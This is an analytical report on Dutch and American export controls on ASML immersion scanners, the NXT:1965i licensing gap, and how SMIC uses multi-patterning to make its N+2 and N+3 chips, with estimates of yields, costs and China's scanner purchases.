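According to CNAS, about 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 went to Chinese companies. This is weak evidence that Dutch licensing was generous, because the 1970i and 1980i needed no Dutch licence for the first eight months of that year. More recent sales are better evidence. TrendForce reported that China still accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026 and bought mostly older DUV equipment. Some of those machines were probably dry scanners, but the Dutch are unlikely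 to have been refusing most applications for the 1980i.

### The NXT:1965i dispute

In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the NXT:1965i, an older immersion scanner that ASML had discontinued. He warned that ASML planned to start shipping it to China by the end of the year, according to the committee's summary of the letter, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) put the date as early as that autumn. Moolenaar expected the buyers to include advanced fabs, and named the memory maker CXMT.

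Moolenaar wanted BIS to remove the upper limit on overlay. That request makes sense only if the 1965i has an overlay worse than 2.40 nm, which would put it just outside the mid-range class.

Suppose ASML shipped a 1965i from its plant in Veldhoven to CXMT, which BIS had not put on the Entity List as of late 2025. The Dutch government would not require a licence, because the machine is less accurate than its limit. The American zero threshold would not apply, because it covers only the mid-range class. The scanner would probably contain too little controlled American content to reach the ordinary 25% threshold. An American audit had found this to be true of an EUV machine before 2020. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 exempt the Netherlands. CXMT could therefore receive a Dutch scanner without any licence, while Lam would need an American licence to sell CXMT an etching machine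 for the same production line.

Moolenaar accused ASML of trying to get around the Dutch controls. He compared the 1965i scanner with the H20, an AI processor that Nvidia designed for China to fit just under existing American limits. The comparison is only partly right, because the 1965i came before the limits on scanners, so ASML did not need to design a machine to fit them.

Moolenaar says this happened because regulators wrote the limits around the machines then on the market. That fits the record, since ASML named only the 1970i and 1980i as newly affected when the Dutch extended their list to 2.40 nm. Regulators could easily have overlooked a discontinued model.

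His evidence that ASML planned to sell the machine was weaker. Moolenaar relied on a January press report about an analyst's forecast, not on a company announcement. He also cited ASML's product page, which offers the 1965i for volume production at nodes below 20 nm. The page is good evidence that the machine can make advanced chips, but not that ASML would sell it to advanced fabs, because it describes what the machine can do for customers anywhere.

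An advanced Chinese fab that cannot get a 1980i would have a much stronger reason to buy a 1965i than a Chinese company making 28 nm chips. The 28 nm company can apply for a licence to buy the more accurate 1980i, so the 1965i would mainly save it paperwork and remove the risk of a refusal. This suggests that selling the 1965i without any licence requirement would help the buyers that the controls were meant to stop, though it doesn't prove that ASML had such customers in mind.

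A similar report from 2023, Tom's Hardware's *ASML May Release China-Specific Versions of Lithography Tools*, described a possible version of the 1980Di that would comply with American rules. ASML denied the report.

To stop the sales, Moolenaar proposed that Rubio persuade the Dutch to treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the 1980i for any Chinese fab. If they refused, BIS would act alone by removing the 2.40 nm limit from its own list and, if necessary, using a foreign direct product rule to control shipments from the Netherlands.

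Removing the limit could be enough to cover advanced fabs if BIS also kept the zero threshold for the expanded class. The Netherlands does not list the 1965i, so ASML would need an American licence to ship one for advanced production. If the Dutch then listed the model, the licensing decision would return to them, as it did with the 1980i. But a fab making only older chips could still buy the machine without a licence, because the zero threshold applies only to advanced production. Moolenaar's first option would cover both kinds of fab, but it would depend on Dutch decisions.

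Removing the limit would also extend the American entry to every immersion scanner, including old second-hand ones like the 2007 model. Japan adopted a similar rule in July 2023 and abandoned it fourteen months later.

ASML does not appear to have publicly answered the charge about the 1965i. In June 2026, when it denied that any EUV machine had reached China, it said it had "consistently adjusted its business" to comply with new export rules, according to Reuters' *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool*. That statement does little to address the charge, because ASML could comply with every current rule and still sell the 1965i to an advanced fab.

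The Dutch government also seems to have avoided the specific question, although it has firmly rejected the broader American campaign, which centres on the MATCH Act, the bill in Congress for wider allied controls. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after discussing the bill in Washington in June. The government formally rejected it in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Later that month, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, as Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reported.

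Sjoerdsma objects to a sweeping bill, but he might still agree to list one more scanner. The Dutch have already extended their list once to include less accurate machines, and could present another extension as their own decision. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the Dutch had extended the list again or that ASML had delivered a 1965i to China.

### Why the buyer matters

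The Entity List covers only goods subject to American export rules, which usually don't apply to scanners that ASML ships from the Netherlands. ASML can therefore sell to many listed Chinese companies unless the Dutch government stops it. The House Select Committee found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies while the US government was tightening the rules for American toolmakers.

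This gap dates back to at least December 2020, when BIS added SMIC to the Entity List but kept a permissive policy for most equipment. BIS continued to approve American sales to the company.

A few months later, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021), members of Congress asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to persuade the Netherlands to block ASML's sales of DUV equipment to SMIC. They also wanted the allies to agree on licensing decisions, so that a customer refused by one country could not buy from another. The first reported American approach to the Dutch about immersion sales came fourteen months later, in May 2022.

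By 2023 SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei. Between 2022 and 2024 it was also among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five big toolmakers, even though the October 2022 rule made American licences for its advanced fabs much harder to get.

The House committee also reports some evidence that the controls have worked. SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips, and China's capacity to make them has grown only slowly since the 2020 listing, while its share of the market for older chips has risen. The listing probably doesn't explain this alone, because the countrywide controls on other tools began in the same period. But naming companies may still have had some effect, even though SMIC has made 7 nm chips.

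The committee calculated that restricted companies accounted for 45% of the combined revenue that four of the five toolmakers earned from China between 2022 and 2024. This includes sales made before a company was restricted, as long as the United States had restricted it by the time of the committee's report. It also includes sales to companies on a Pentagon list and on a list that limits investment, though neither listing necessarily requires a licence for equipment. The revenue covers every kind of tool and service, not just scanners. The committee stresses that it was not looking for illegal sales.

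Even so, the companies on its list were buying equipment for every stage of chipmaking. The figure supports the argument that restricting named companies leaves too much of the equipment market open, but it doesn't show how many immersion scanners went to advanced fabs.

### New companies and the affiliates rule

A list of names also gives Chinese officials a reason to create new companies. The clearest case in the House committee's report involves a group of chip companies that belong to the city of Shenzhen through the same state investment company:

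- Pengxinwei (PXW), a Huawei-linked fab that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2022;
- Pengxinxu (PST) and SwaySure, which BIS listed in December 2024; and
- SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment and hopes to replace ASML and the other foreign suppliers.

For two years, American toolmakers needed a licence to sell to PXW because it was listed, but PST and SwaySure, which had the same owner, were not. The committee thinks Lam may have moved some sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes between 2023 and 2024, though it does not claim that Lam broke the law.

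BIS tried to make this harder in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions down a chain of companies as long as each owns at least half of the next. Exporters therefore have to check who owns their customers, not just the customers' names.

The rule would not have solved the Shenzhen case, because it extends restrictions from a listed company only to the companies it owns, and PXW did not own PST or SwaySure. BIS would have had to list the parent all three shared to restrict them all automatically. The committee also says that Chinese companies can work together to evade controls without any formal corporate link.

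The rule's one-year suspension under the trade truce was due to end in November 2026, so the rule applies again unless BIS extended the suspension. Either way, it has little effect on ASML's shipments from Veldhoven, because it applies the Entity List restrictions to more buyers without bringing more Dutch machines under American law.

### Checking a scanner after delivery

When an export decision depends on the buyer, officials also need to know who uses the machine later and what for. During the consultation on the October 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that Chinese chipmakers sometimes resell equipment, or a whole production line, to companies that make military products. The commenter doubted that the US government could control a tool once it was in China.

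BIS acknowledged the concern but pointed to existing safeguards. In many cases, a company already needs permission to transfer a controlled tool within China. Toolmakers usually have staff on site to help run the equipment, and some licences require Chinese import certificates, which help American officials look for diversion.

These safeguards have weaknesses. A legal duty to ask permission does not help officials detect a company that fails to ask. A toolmaker's engineers may see what is happening in the fab, but their employer has a reason not to report a customer it wants to keep. Washington's limits on US persons have also kept many American engineers away from the most advanced fabs, where their information would be most useful. The import certificates depend on the cooperation of the Chinese government, which wants its chipmakers to obtain the tools.

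In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over more resales. BIS (2024) treats a change in a machine's user or use within China as a transfer. If ASML sends a scanner to a Chinese warehouse and then installs it at the fab it was always meant for, there is no transfer. But if an unlisted Chinese chipmaker resells a mid-range or older scanner to one of the specially marked companies on the Entity List, the resale can require an American licence because of the chips inside the machine.

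Under these rules, ASML may be able to ship an older scanner from the Netherlands to a marked company without an American licence, but a Chinese reseller needs one to sell that company the same scanner second-hand. BIS also has much less power over the reseller than over ASML. It could threaten to put the reseller on the Entity List, but it would first have to find out about the sale.

Secretly moving a scanner would at least be difficult, because immersion scanners are large machines that need careful installation and regular maintenance. ASML would probably notice if one disappeared from a fab it serviced. Changing what a scanner makes is easier. A fab could buy a 1980i for 28 nm chips and later use it for some layers of a 7 nm chip without moving it. The House committee warns about both, and CNAS adds that barred companies can keep using machines they bought before the controls.

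The committee recommends that toolmakers sell only to the final user, notify BIS of their exports and fit machines with location trackers. Those measures would make it harder to conceal a scanner's final user by buying through an intermediary, or to move the scanner to another company. But a tracker would not show that a fab had started using the scanner to make a more advanced chip in the same building.

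## How do older scanners make advanced chips?

Fabs make advanced chips on older immersion scanners by multi-patterning. A fab can split one layer between several exposures, or it can print coarse lines once and multiply them with deposition and etching machines. The scanner's optics are the same for 7 nm chips as for 28 nm chips, and in both cases the machine prints lines about 40 nm wide with gaps of the same width, a pitch of 80 nm. SMIC's newest process uses multi-patterning to make wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm.

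### Two exposures for one layer

The simpler method is to split the layer between two reticles, which is called litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, a pitch of 40 nm. The fab puts every other line on one reticle and the rest on another, so the lines on each reticle have a pitch of 80 nm. It exposes the first reticle, narrows the printed lines to 20 nm, and etches them into a hard mask, a tough film that holds the pattern until both halves are etched. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist, exposes the second reticle 40 nm to the side, and etches again. EE Journal (2013) described this as two ordinary lithography steps, one for half the pattern and one for "the bits in between".

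The exposures are hard to align. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm off, every line has a 17 nm gap on one side and a 23 nm gap on the other, and current leaks more easily across the narrower gap. A fab could reach a 20 nm pitch the same way with four exposures, but all four would have to line up with each other, and the same 3 nm error would take up almost a third of a 10 nm gap.

### Multiplying lines with spacers

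Self-aligned double patterning gets around this by placing all the lines with a single exposure. To go from a pitch of 80 nm to 40 nm, the fab:

1. prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, trims them to 20 nm wide, and etches them into a sacrificial layer, where they form ridges called mandrels;
2. deposits a film 20 nm thick over the mandrels and the floor between them;
3. etches straight down by 20 nm, which clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves thin walls, called spacers, on the sides of the mandrels;
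4. etches away the mandrels; and
5. uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the lines into the hard mask.

Each mandrel has two sides, so one printed line becomes two. The film's thickness sets the width of the new lines, and their position does not depend on a second exposure.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning does this twice. For a 20 nm pitch, the fab starts with mandrels 30 nm wide, still at an 80 nm pitch, and deposits a film 10 nm thick. This produces spacers 10 nm wide at a 40 nm pitch. The fab etches their pattern into a second sacrificial layer to make new mandrels, then deposits another 10 nm film, producing lines 10 nm wide at a 20 nm pitch. *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM*, by the lithography engineer chentfred, describes a similar process in which the first spacers serve as the second mandrels.

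In one version of the process, the spacers mark out the insulation rather than the wires, and copper fills the trenches in between (Siemens, 2015).

The table counts the steps in simple versions of each method, up to the point where the finished lines are in the hard mask. It leaves out coating, cleaning and measurement.

| Method | Pitch | Exposures | Spacer depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
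| One immersion exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two exposures and etches (LELE) | 40 nm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 40 nm | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 20 nm | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| One EUV exposure | 26 nm or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An EUV scanner can print the 40 nm pitch directly, with one exposure and one etch. A standard EUV scanner has a working half-pitch of 13 nm, or a pitch of 26 nm, so a 20 nm pitch would need double patterning even with EUV. EUV therefore saves the most steps at pitches between about 26 and 80 nm, a range that includes SMIC's finest wires today. *Integrated self-aligned quadruple patterning flow for sub-7nm application* (Liu, Thibaut and colleagues, 2019) compares immersion with quadruple patterning to EUV with double patterning for pitches below 30 nm.

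Spacers also move much of the work from the scanner to other machines. Going from 80 nm to 20 nm takes two depositions and six more etches, but no extra exposures for the lines themselves. Export controls on deposition and etching tools can therefore make multi-patterning harder even for a fab that already has all the scanners it needs.

### Cutting the lines

Spacers only produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs short wires that start and stop in specific places. The fab has to add more exposures to cut the lines, or to block the etch where it does not want a wire. Abercrombie points out in the Siemens articles that neither the mandrel mask nor the block mask looks like an ordinary reticle. The designer may have to lengthen a shape or add one that the circuit does not need, and then remove the excess with the block mask.

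Overlay becomes the limit again at this stage. At a 20 nm pitch, the lines and gaps are each 10 nm wide. A cut has to go all the way across one line without touching the next. If the fab aims each edge of the cut at the middle of a gap, it has 5 nm to spare on either side. In general the margin is a quarter of the pitch:

| Pitch | Margin for a cut | Share used by a 2.4 nm overlay error |
|---|---|---|
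| 80 nm | 20 nm | 12% |
| 40 nm | 10 nm | 24% |
| 20 nm | 5 nm | 48% |

The 2.4 nm in the last column is the upper limit of the mid-range class in the export rules. The margin also has to cover mismatch between scanners, errors in the size of the cut, and errors in the position of the lines, which shift if a mandrel is slightly too wide or a film slightly too thick.

Engineers can loosen this constraint by making neighbouring lines from two different materials. An etch can then remove one material without damaging the other, so the cut can safely overlap the neighbouring line. At a 20 nm pitch, this raises the margin from 5 nm to 15 nm, because the nearest line that the etch could damage is two lines away. SemiWiki notes that this approach needs at least three masks.

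Cuts that are too close together for one immersion exposure also have to go on separate masks. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, describes a patent application that SMIC first filed in October 2024, in which a layer made with quadruple patterning would need one mask for the mandrels and up to four more for cuts and blocks. By the count used above, that is five exposures, two depositions and eleven etches. A layer coarse enough for EUV to print directly could take one exposure and one etch.

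Quadruple patterning also gives the designer less freedom. Spacers from one film are all the same width, and the lines come in related groups of four, so it is hard to put a wide power line among narrow signal lines or to change the spacing in one corner of the chip. In its application, SMIC proposes easing this by dividing the chip into zones. Some zones would use quadruple patterning at a pitch of 24 nm, and others would use two ordinary exposures at 38 nm or more, where shapes and spacing can vary. The two kinds of zone would share several masks, so the total would stay at five. chentfred points out that this gives up transistor density to make the chip easier to design.

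In *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, chentfred analyzes a patented process from the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier and argues that the first mask could define wires that turn corners, not just straight ones, as long as they follow a grid. The patent describes a solution but doesn't show that a fab can use it on thousands of wafers a month.

### How defects compound

Every added step can ruin a chip. If each step leaves 99% of the chips undamaged and the failures are independent, 82% of the chips survive 20 added steps (0.99²⁰) and 55% survive 60.

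| Success rate per step | After 20 added steps | After 60 added steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

The five-mask layer described above takes 16 more steps than a single EUV exposure and etch, so only four such layers would add 64 steps. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7 nm chip has about a dozen critical layers that an immersion fab must expose two to four times, although most will not need all five masks.

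The table also shows how a fab with poor yields can recover. Raising the yield of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the share that survives 60 steps from about half to nearly all. Fabs make this improvement by running a lot of wafers and tracing each defect to its cause.

### Chips without EUV before the controls

Chipmakers used these methods long before the export controls. Semiconductor Digest reported that fabs had used self-aligned double patterning in volume production for many years, and that a memory fab had reportedly adopted self-aligned quadruple patterning.

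TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018 using immersion scanners. Its first EUV process, N7+, came later and had Huawei as its only customer, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study from the teardown laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Intel also did without EUV on the process it first called 10 nm and later renamed Intel 7, which spaced transistor gates about 54 nm apart. SMIC's newest process does not quite match that spacing, with gates 57 nm apart.

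SMIC still had to develop its own version, with its own engineers and whatever tools it could buy.

### What analysts found inside SMIC's chips

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 and does not label them in nanometres. Outsiders have had to work out what these processes are by buying products, cutting the chips open and measuring them under electron microscopes.

SMIC's 7 nm process came to market in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips made on its N+1 process. In late 2023 Huawei released the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor made on SMIC's N+2 process. Its predecessor was made on TSMC's 5 nm process, so Huawei went back a generation to make the chip in China. Huawei used N+2 again for its next two flagship phone processors.

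In 2025, Chinese reports said that a Huawei laptop contained SMIC's first 5 nm chip. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reported that TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was another N+2 product. That December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, though some press reports call it a 5 nm process.

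In June 2026, the STEEL laboratory published detailed measurements comparing the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The N+2 pitches in the table are calculated from the percentage changes STEEL reported. M0 is the lowest layer of wiring, just above the transistors, and M1 and M2 are the next two layers up. A standard cell is the basic block from which designers assemble logic, and its height helps determine how many fit on a chip.

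| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 wire pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 wire pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 wire pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |

The wires in N+2 are all coarse enough for double patterning, but the M0 wires in N+3 are too fine. To reach their 32.5 nm pitch by doubling, SMIC would have to print lines at a pitch of 65 nm, and no immersion scanner can go below about 72 nm in one exposure. The cross-sections are consistent with quadruple patterning. The M0 wires alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of small repeating error that two rounds of spacers leave. STEEL Team and colleagues also inferred that SMIC makes the transistor fins by printing lines at a pitch of 128 nm and dividing it by four, to 32 nm.

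Oddly, the layers with the finest features start from the coarsest printed lines. M0 and the fins use quadruple patterning and need a printed pitch of about 130 nm, which a good dry scanner can manage. M1, at 38 nm, uses double patterning and needs a printed pitch of 76 nm, close to the limit of immersion. The double-patterned layers therefore require the most from the scanner's resolution, while the quadruple-patterned layers probably require more from its overlay, because the cuts have to land on much narrower lines.

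SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, only 5% more than the 108 million in TSMC's N6. Its M0 wires are 19% closer together than those in N6, so the headline comparison of wire pitches overstates N+3's density advantage. Some of N+3's density also comes from its layout rather than from finer lines. SMIC uses two fins per transistor where early designs used three or four, isolates neighbouring cells with one narrow break instead of two, and puts the gate's contact directly on top of the working part of the transistor. N6 also uses the first two methods, but not the third.

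A cross-section can show whether a fab doubled or quadrupled its lines, but STEEL Team and colleagues note that it does not identify the wavelength of the light. The conclusion that SMIC works without EUV therefore depends on the export ban as well as the teardown.

Density alone does not make these chips equal to the best ones. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in leading Android phones from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. The difference comes partly from Huawei's designs and partly from the more advanced processes that Apple can buy from TSMC.

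When analysts examined Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro in October 2026, N+3 was still the most advanced SMIC process they had found in a product. The processor has two dies, or pieces of silicon, bonded face to face. According to Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper die is made on N+3 and does most of the computing, while the lower die is made on N+2 and holds the cache memory. Huawei improved its newest chip mainly by stacking silicon rather than by using a finer process. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used.

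### Yields and costs

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates vary widely. LaPedus collected several in mid-2025. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 60 to 70%, up from less than 40% when production began in the second half of 2023. He believed that a "5.5 nm" process was still on a pilot line, with yields below 20%. The consultant Sam Wang modelled three Huawei chips (a phone processor and two sizes of AI accelerator). His yield estimates were lower than Sankar's for 7 nm but mostly higher for 5 nm.

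The American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, and costs 40 to 50% above TSMC's. Both figures come from a March 2025 TechPowerUp article, which presented the costs as a projection. Sohail, in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, reported a tipster's claim that yields were 60 to 70%, and noted that others disputed it.

| Estimate | 7 nm-class yield | 5 nm-class yield | Basis |
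|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen, in LaPedus | 60–70% | Below 20% | Supply-chain checks |
| Sam Wang, in LaPedus | 25–46% | 15–36% | Model of three chips |
| American Enterprise Institute | None given | As low as 20% | News item |
| Tipster, in Sohail | None given | 60–70% | Rumour |

The tipster's figure deserves little weight because it is the same range TD Cowen gave for 7 nm and it circulated months before anyone had found an N+3 chip in a product.

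The gap between TD Cowen and Wang at 7 nm is easier to explain, because yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with D defects per unit of area, the share of chips of area A that have none is:

$$\text{yield} = e^{-D A}$$

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm². If 65% of such chips worked, D would be about 0.31 per square centimetre. The same process would then yield 29% of dies measuring 400 mm² and 13% of dies measuring 665 mm². According to the research group Epoch AI, those are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 and 910C AI processors, respectively, each of which contains two. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies for the 950 to improve yields at SMIC. Designers can also include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so actual accelerator yields should be somewhat higher than this formula predicts. Still,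 a yield for phone chips is a poor guide to yields for AI chips unless it is adjusted for die size.

The estimate that SMIC's process costs 40 to 50% more could refer to the cost per wafer or per working chip. If it is per wafer, the difference per working chip is far larger. Suppose 80% of the chips on a TSMC wafer work, but only 20% of those on an SMIC wafer do. SMIC then gets a quarter as many working chips from a wafer that costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much, so each one costs 5.6 to 6 times as much. If the estimate already accounts for defective chips, the extra cost is modest and a state-backed company could easily absorb it. That reading is hard to reconcile with a 20% yield unless SMIC's wafers are very cheap.

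Much of the extra cost comes from longer production time. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The extra deposition, etching and inspection also take up machine time, and a wafer that spends longer in the fab delays the next one.

These yield figures are probably out of date for N+3 because they predate Huawei's sale of phones with N+3 chips. According to TD Cowen, SMIC's 7 nm yield rose by more than half in under two years. Improving the yield of each of 60 steps by less than 1% would produce that rise. N+3's yield may have improved similarly, but the process is harder. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly spaced wires, in remarks reproduced by 3dtested.

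### How far immersion can go

If resolution were the only limit, SMIC could make considerably finer wires than it does now. The finest wires in its N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, and chentfred calculates that quadruple patterning with an immersion scanner can reach 19 nm. At the 24 nm pitch in SMIC's patent application, a standard cell could be 156 nm tall, which is within the range TSMC uses for its 3 nm and 2 nm processes.

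STEEL Team and colleagues worked out what SMIC's next two processes might look like. For N+4, SMIC could fit four M0 wires into each cell instead of five, reduce the cell height to 198 nm and place the gates 54 nm apart. That would give about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. But M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning, and M1 might have to shrink too. SMIC would then need quadruple patterning for two or three wiring layers instead of one, with the cuts and overlay problems each brings.

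For N+5, SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would free space on the front and allow some pitches to be wider. The density could reach 164 million, similar to one version of Intel's 18A process. SMIC would have to thin the wafer and align features on the back with transistors on the front, which it has not yet done in any product that analysts have examined. Each of these changes is plausible by itself, but STEEL Team and colleagues expect the combination to be slow, expensive and less tolerant of errors.

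Epoch AI is more pessimistic about timing. It expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade. It expects N+4 to increase density by only about 20%, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis projects. The TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin processors has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep improving and stay about that far ahead.

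Engineers who argue about whether China can make "5 nm" chips often mean different things by the label, which is loosely defined. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* gives a metal pitch of 24 to 32 nm for 7 and 5 nm devices, but the tightest wires in TSMC's N6 have a pitch of about 40 nm. N+3 could count as 5 nm by its finest wires and 7 nm by its density. Density is the better test because it determines how much circuitry fits on the chip.

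A fab might print 24 nm lines well in a laboratory and still lose most of its chips to misplaced cuts. chentfred mostly asks how few masks a pattern needs, and shows that clever use of spacers can keep the number down. TechInsights and Epoch AI put more weight on yield and cost. The optical calculation is sound, so the open question about 5 nm is mostly whether SMIC can get enough working chips from each wafer, which only more production will settle.

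Huawei's plans suggest it does not want to depend on ever finer lines. Its LogicFolding method, used in the Kirin 9050 Pro, splits blocks of circuitry between stacked dies so that signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across. Huawei says this raised the density from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Those figures divide the transistors in both dies by the area of one. They also use a different method from the teardown measurement of 113 million on N+3, so neither is comparable with TSMC's figures.

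The power savings may matter more. Huawei reports that the new chip's AI circuits use 66% less power for the same performance, and its graphics circuits 58% less. The research firm Bernstein thinks stacking has narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, but says Huawei still has to solve yield and heat problems in mass production. Stacking also uses twice as much silicon per chip, and SMIC has to make all of it with the same multi-patterning. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend AI processor with LogicFolding until 2030.

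## How many advanced chips can China's scanners make?

ASML probably sold about 220 immersion scanners to fabs in China between 2023 and 2025. Eight of them could print every AI die that Huawei reportedly wants to make in 2026, even if four out of five dies fail. A shortage of scanners is therefore unlikely to limit China's output of AI chips this year, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is more likely to do so.

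### What China bought

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures showing that China's share of ASML's immersion sales was 26% in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML (2025) reported selling 125 immersion scanners worldwide in 2023 and 129 in 2024, so about 56 went to China in 2023 and 90 in 2024.

| Year | ASML's system sales to China | Immersion scanners sold worldwide | Immersion scanners sold to China |
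|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | About 30 at most |
| 2023 | €6.4 billion | 125 | 56 |
| 2024 | €8.9 billion | 129 | 90 |
| 2025 | About €8.1 billion | 131 | Perhaps 74 |
| 2026 (forecast) | About €9 billion, including servicing | – | – |

The figure for 2022 is an upper bound. ASML sold fewer machines in total that year than in 2023, and if it also sold fewer immersion scanners, China's 26% share was at most about 30 scanners.

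The count for 2025 is an estimate. ASML sold 279 DUV scanners that year, 47% of them immersion models (ASML 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of the company's sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The article describes both figures as shares of units, but the 41% matches ASML's own figure for share by value, so the 33% is probably by value too. If China's share of immersion units fell by the same proportion from 2024, it was about 56% in 2025, or 74 scanners.

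ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) gives the company's sales forecast for the year as €44 billion to €45 billion, so China would spend about €9 billion. In 2024 it spent €10.2 billion, or 36% of ASML's €28.3 billion in sales. Both figures include servicing. China's share of ASML's sales would therefore fall by nearly half in two years, but its spending would fall by only about an eighth because ASML's total sales have grown so much.

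The House committee's revenue figures cover fabs located in China, which would include the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix own there. If its scanner figures do the same, some of the 90 scanners sold in 2024 went to Korean companies rather than Chinese ones.

### Buying ahead of the controls

China lost access to ASML's best immersion scanners around the end of 2023. China's share of immersion sales rose from 26% to 45% that year. In 2024 its orders for the two best models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero, while orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

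Those changes give a rough idea of how many of the better machines China got. If all 90 scanners sold in 2024 were 1980is, and 1980i sales had nearly tripled from 2023, then a little over 30 of the 56 scanners sold in 2023 were 1980is and around 25 were better models. Orders and deliveries can fall in different years, so the real number of better models could easily be ten higher or lower.

The Dutch licence requirement for the 1980i followed in September 2024. China accounted for 47% of ASML's system sales (€2.8 billion) in the third quarter of that year and 27% (€1.9 billion) in the fourth. Buyers had almost no formal notice, but they had probably expected tighter rules.

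Sales did not collapse afterwards. China made up 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025, well above the "a bit over 25%" that its chief executive had predicted in 2024. *Financial performance*, from ASML's 2025 annual report, says that the DUV business in China was stronger than the company had expected.

There may have been another rush in 2026. ASML's revenue from mainland China more than doubled between the second and third quarters, according to CFi.CN, while Congress was considering a ban on all immersion sales there. But the second quarter had been weak, and a few large deliveries can greatly change a single quarter's revenue. ASML attributes the increase to China's continued fab construction, which it expects to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

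Fear of new controls also doesn't fully explain why China's share jumped to 70% in 2024, because other customers happened to buy far fewer scanners that year. ASML sold 34 more immersion scanners to China than in 2023 but only four more worldwide, so its sales to everyone else fell from 69 to 39. Taiwan's share of all system sales dropped from 30% to 11%.

### The size of the fleet

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), written by a lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, puts the number of ASML immersion scanners operating in China at about 350, worth over $25 billion. That is a little over $71 million each, which is reasonable, since ASML's average price for an immersion scanner in 2024 was about €74 million.

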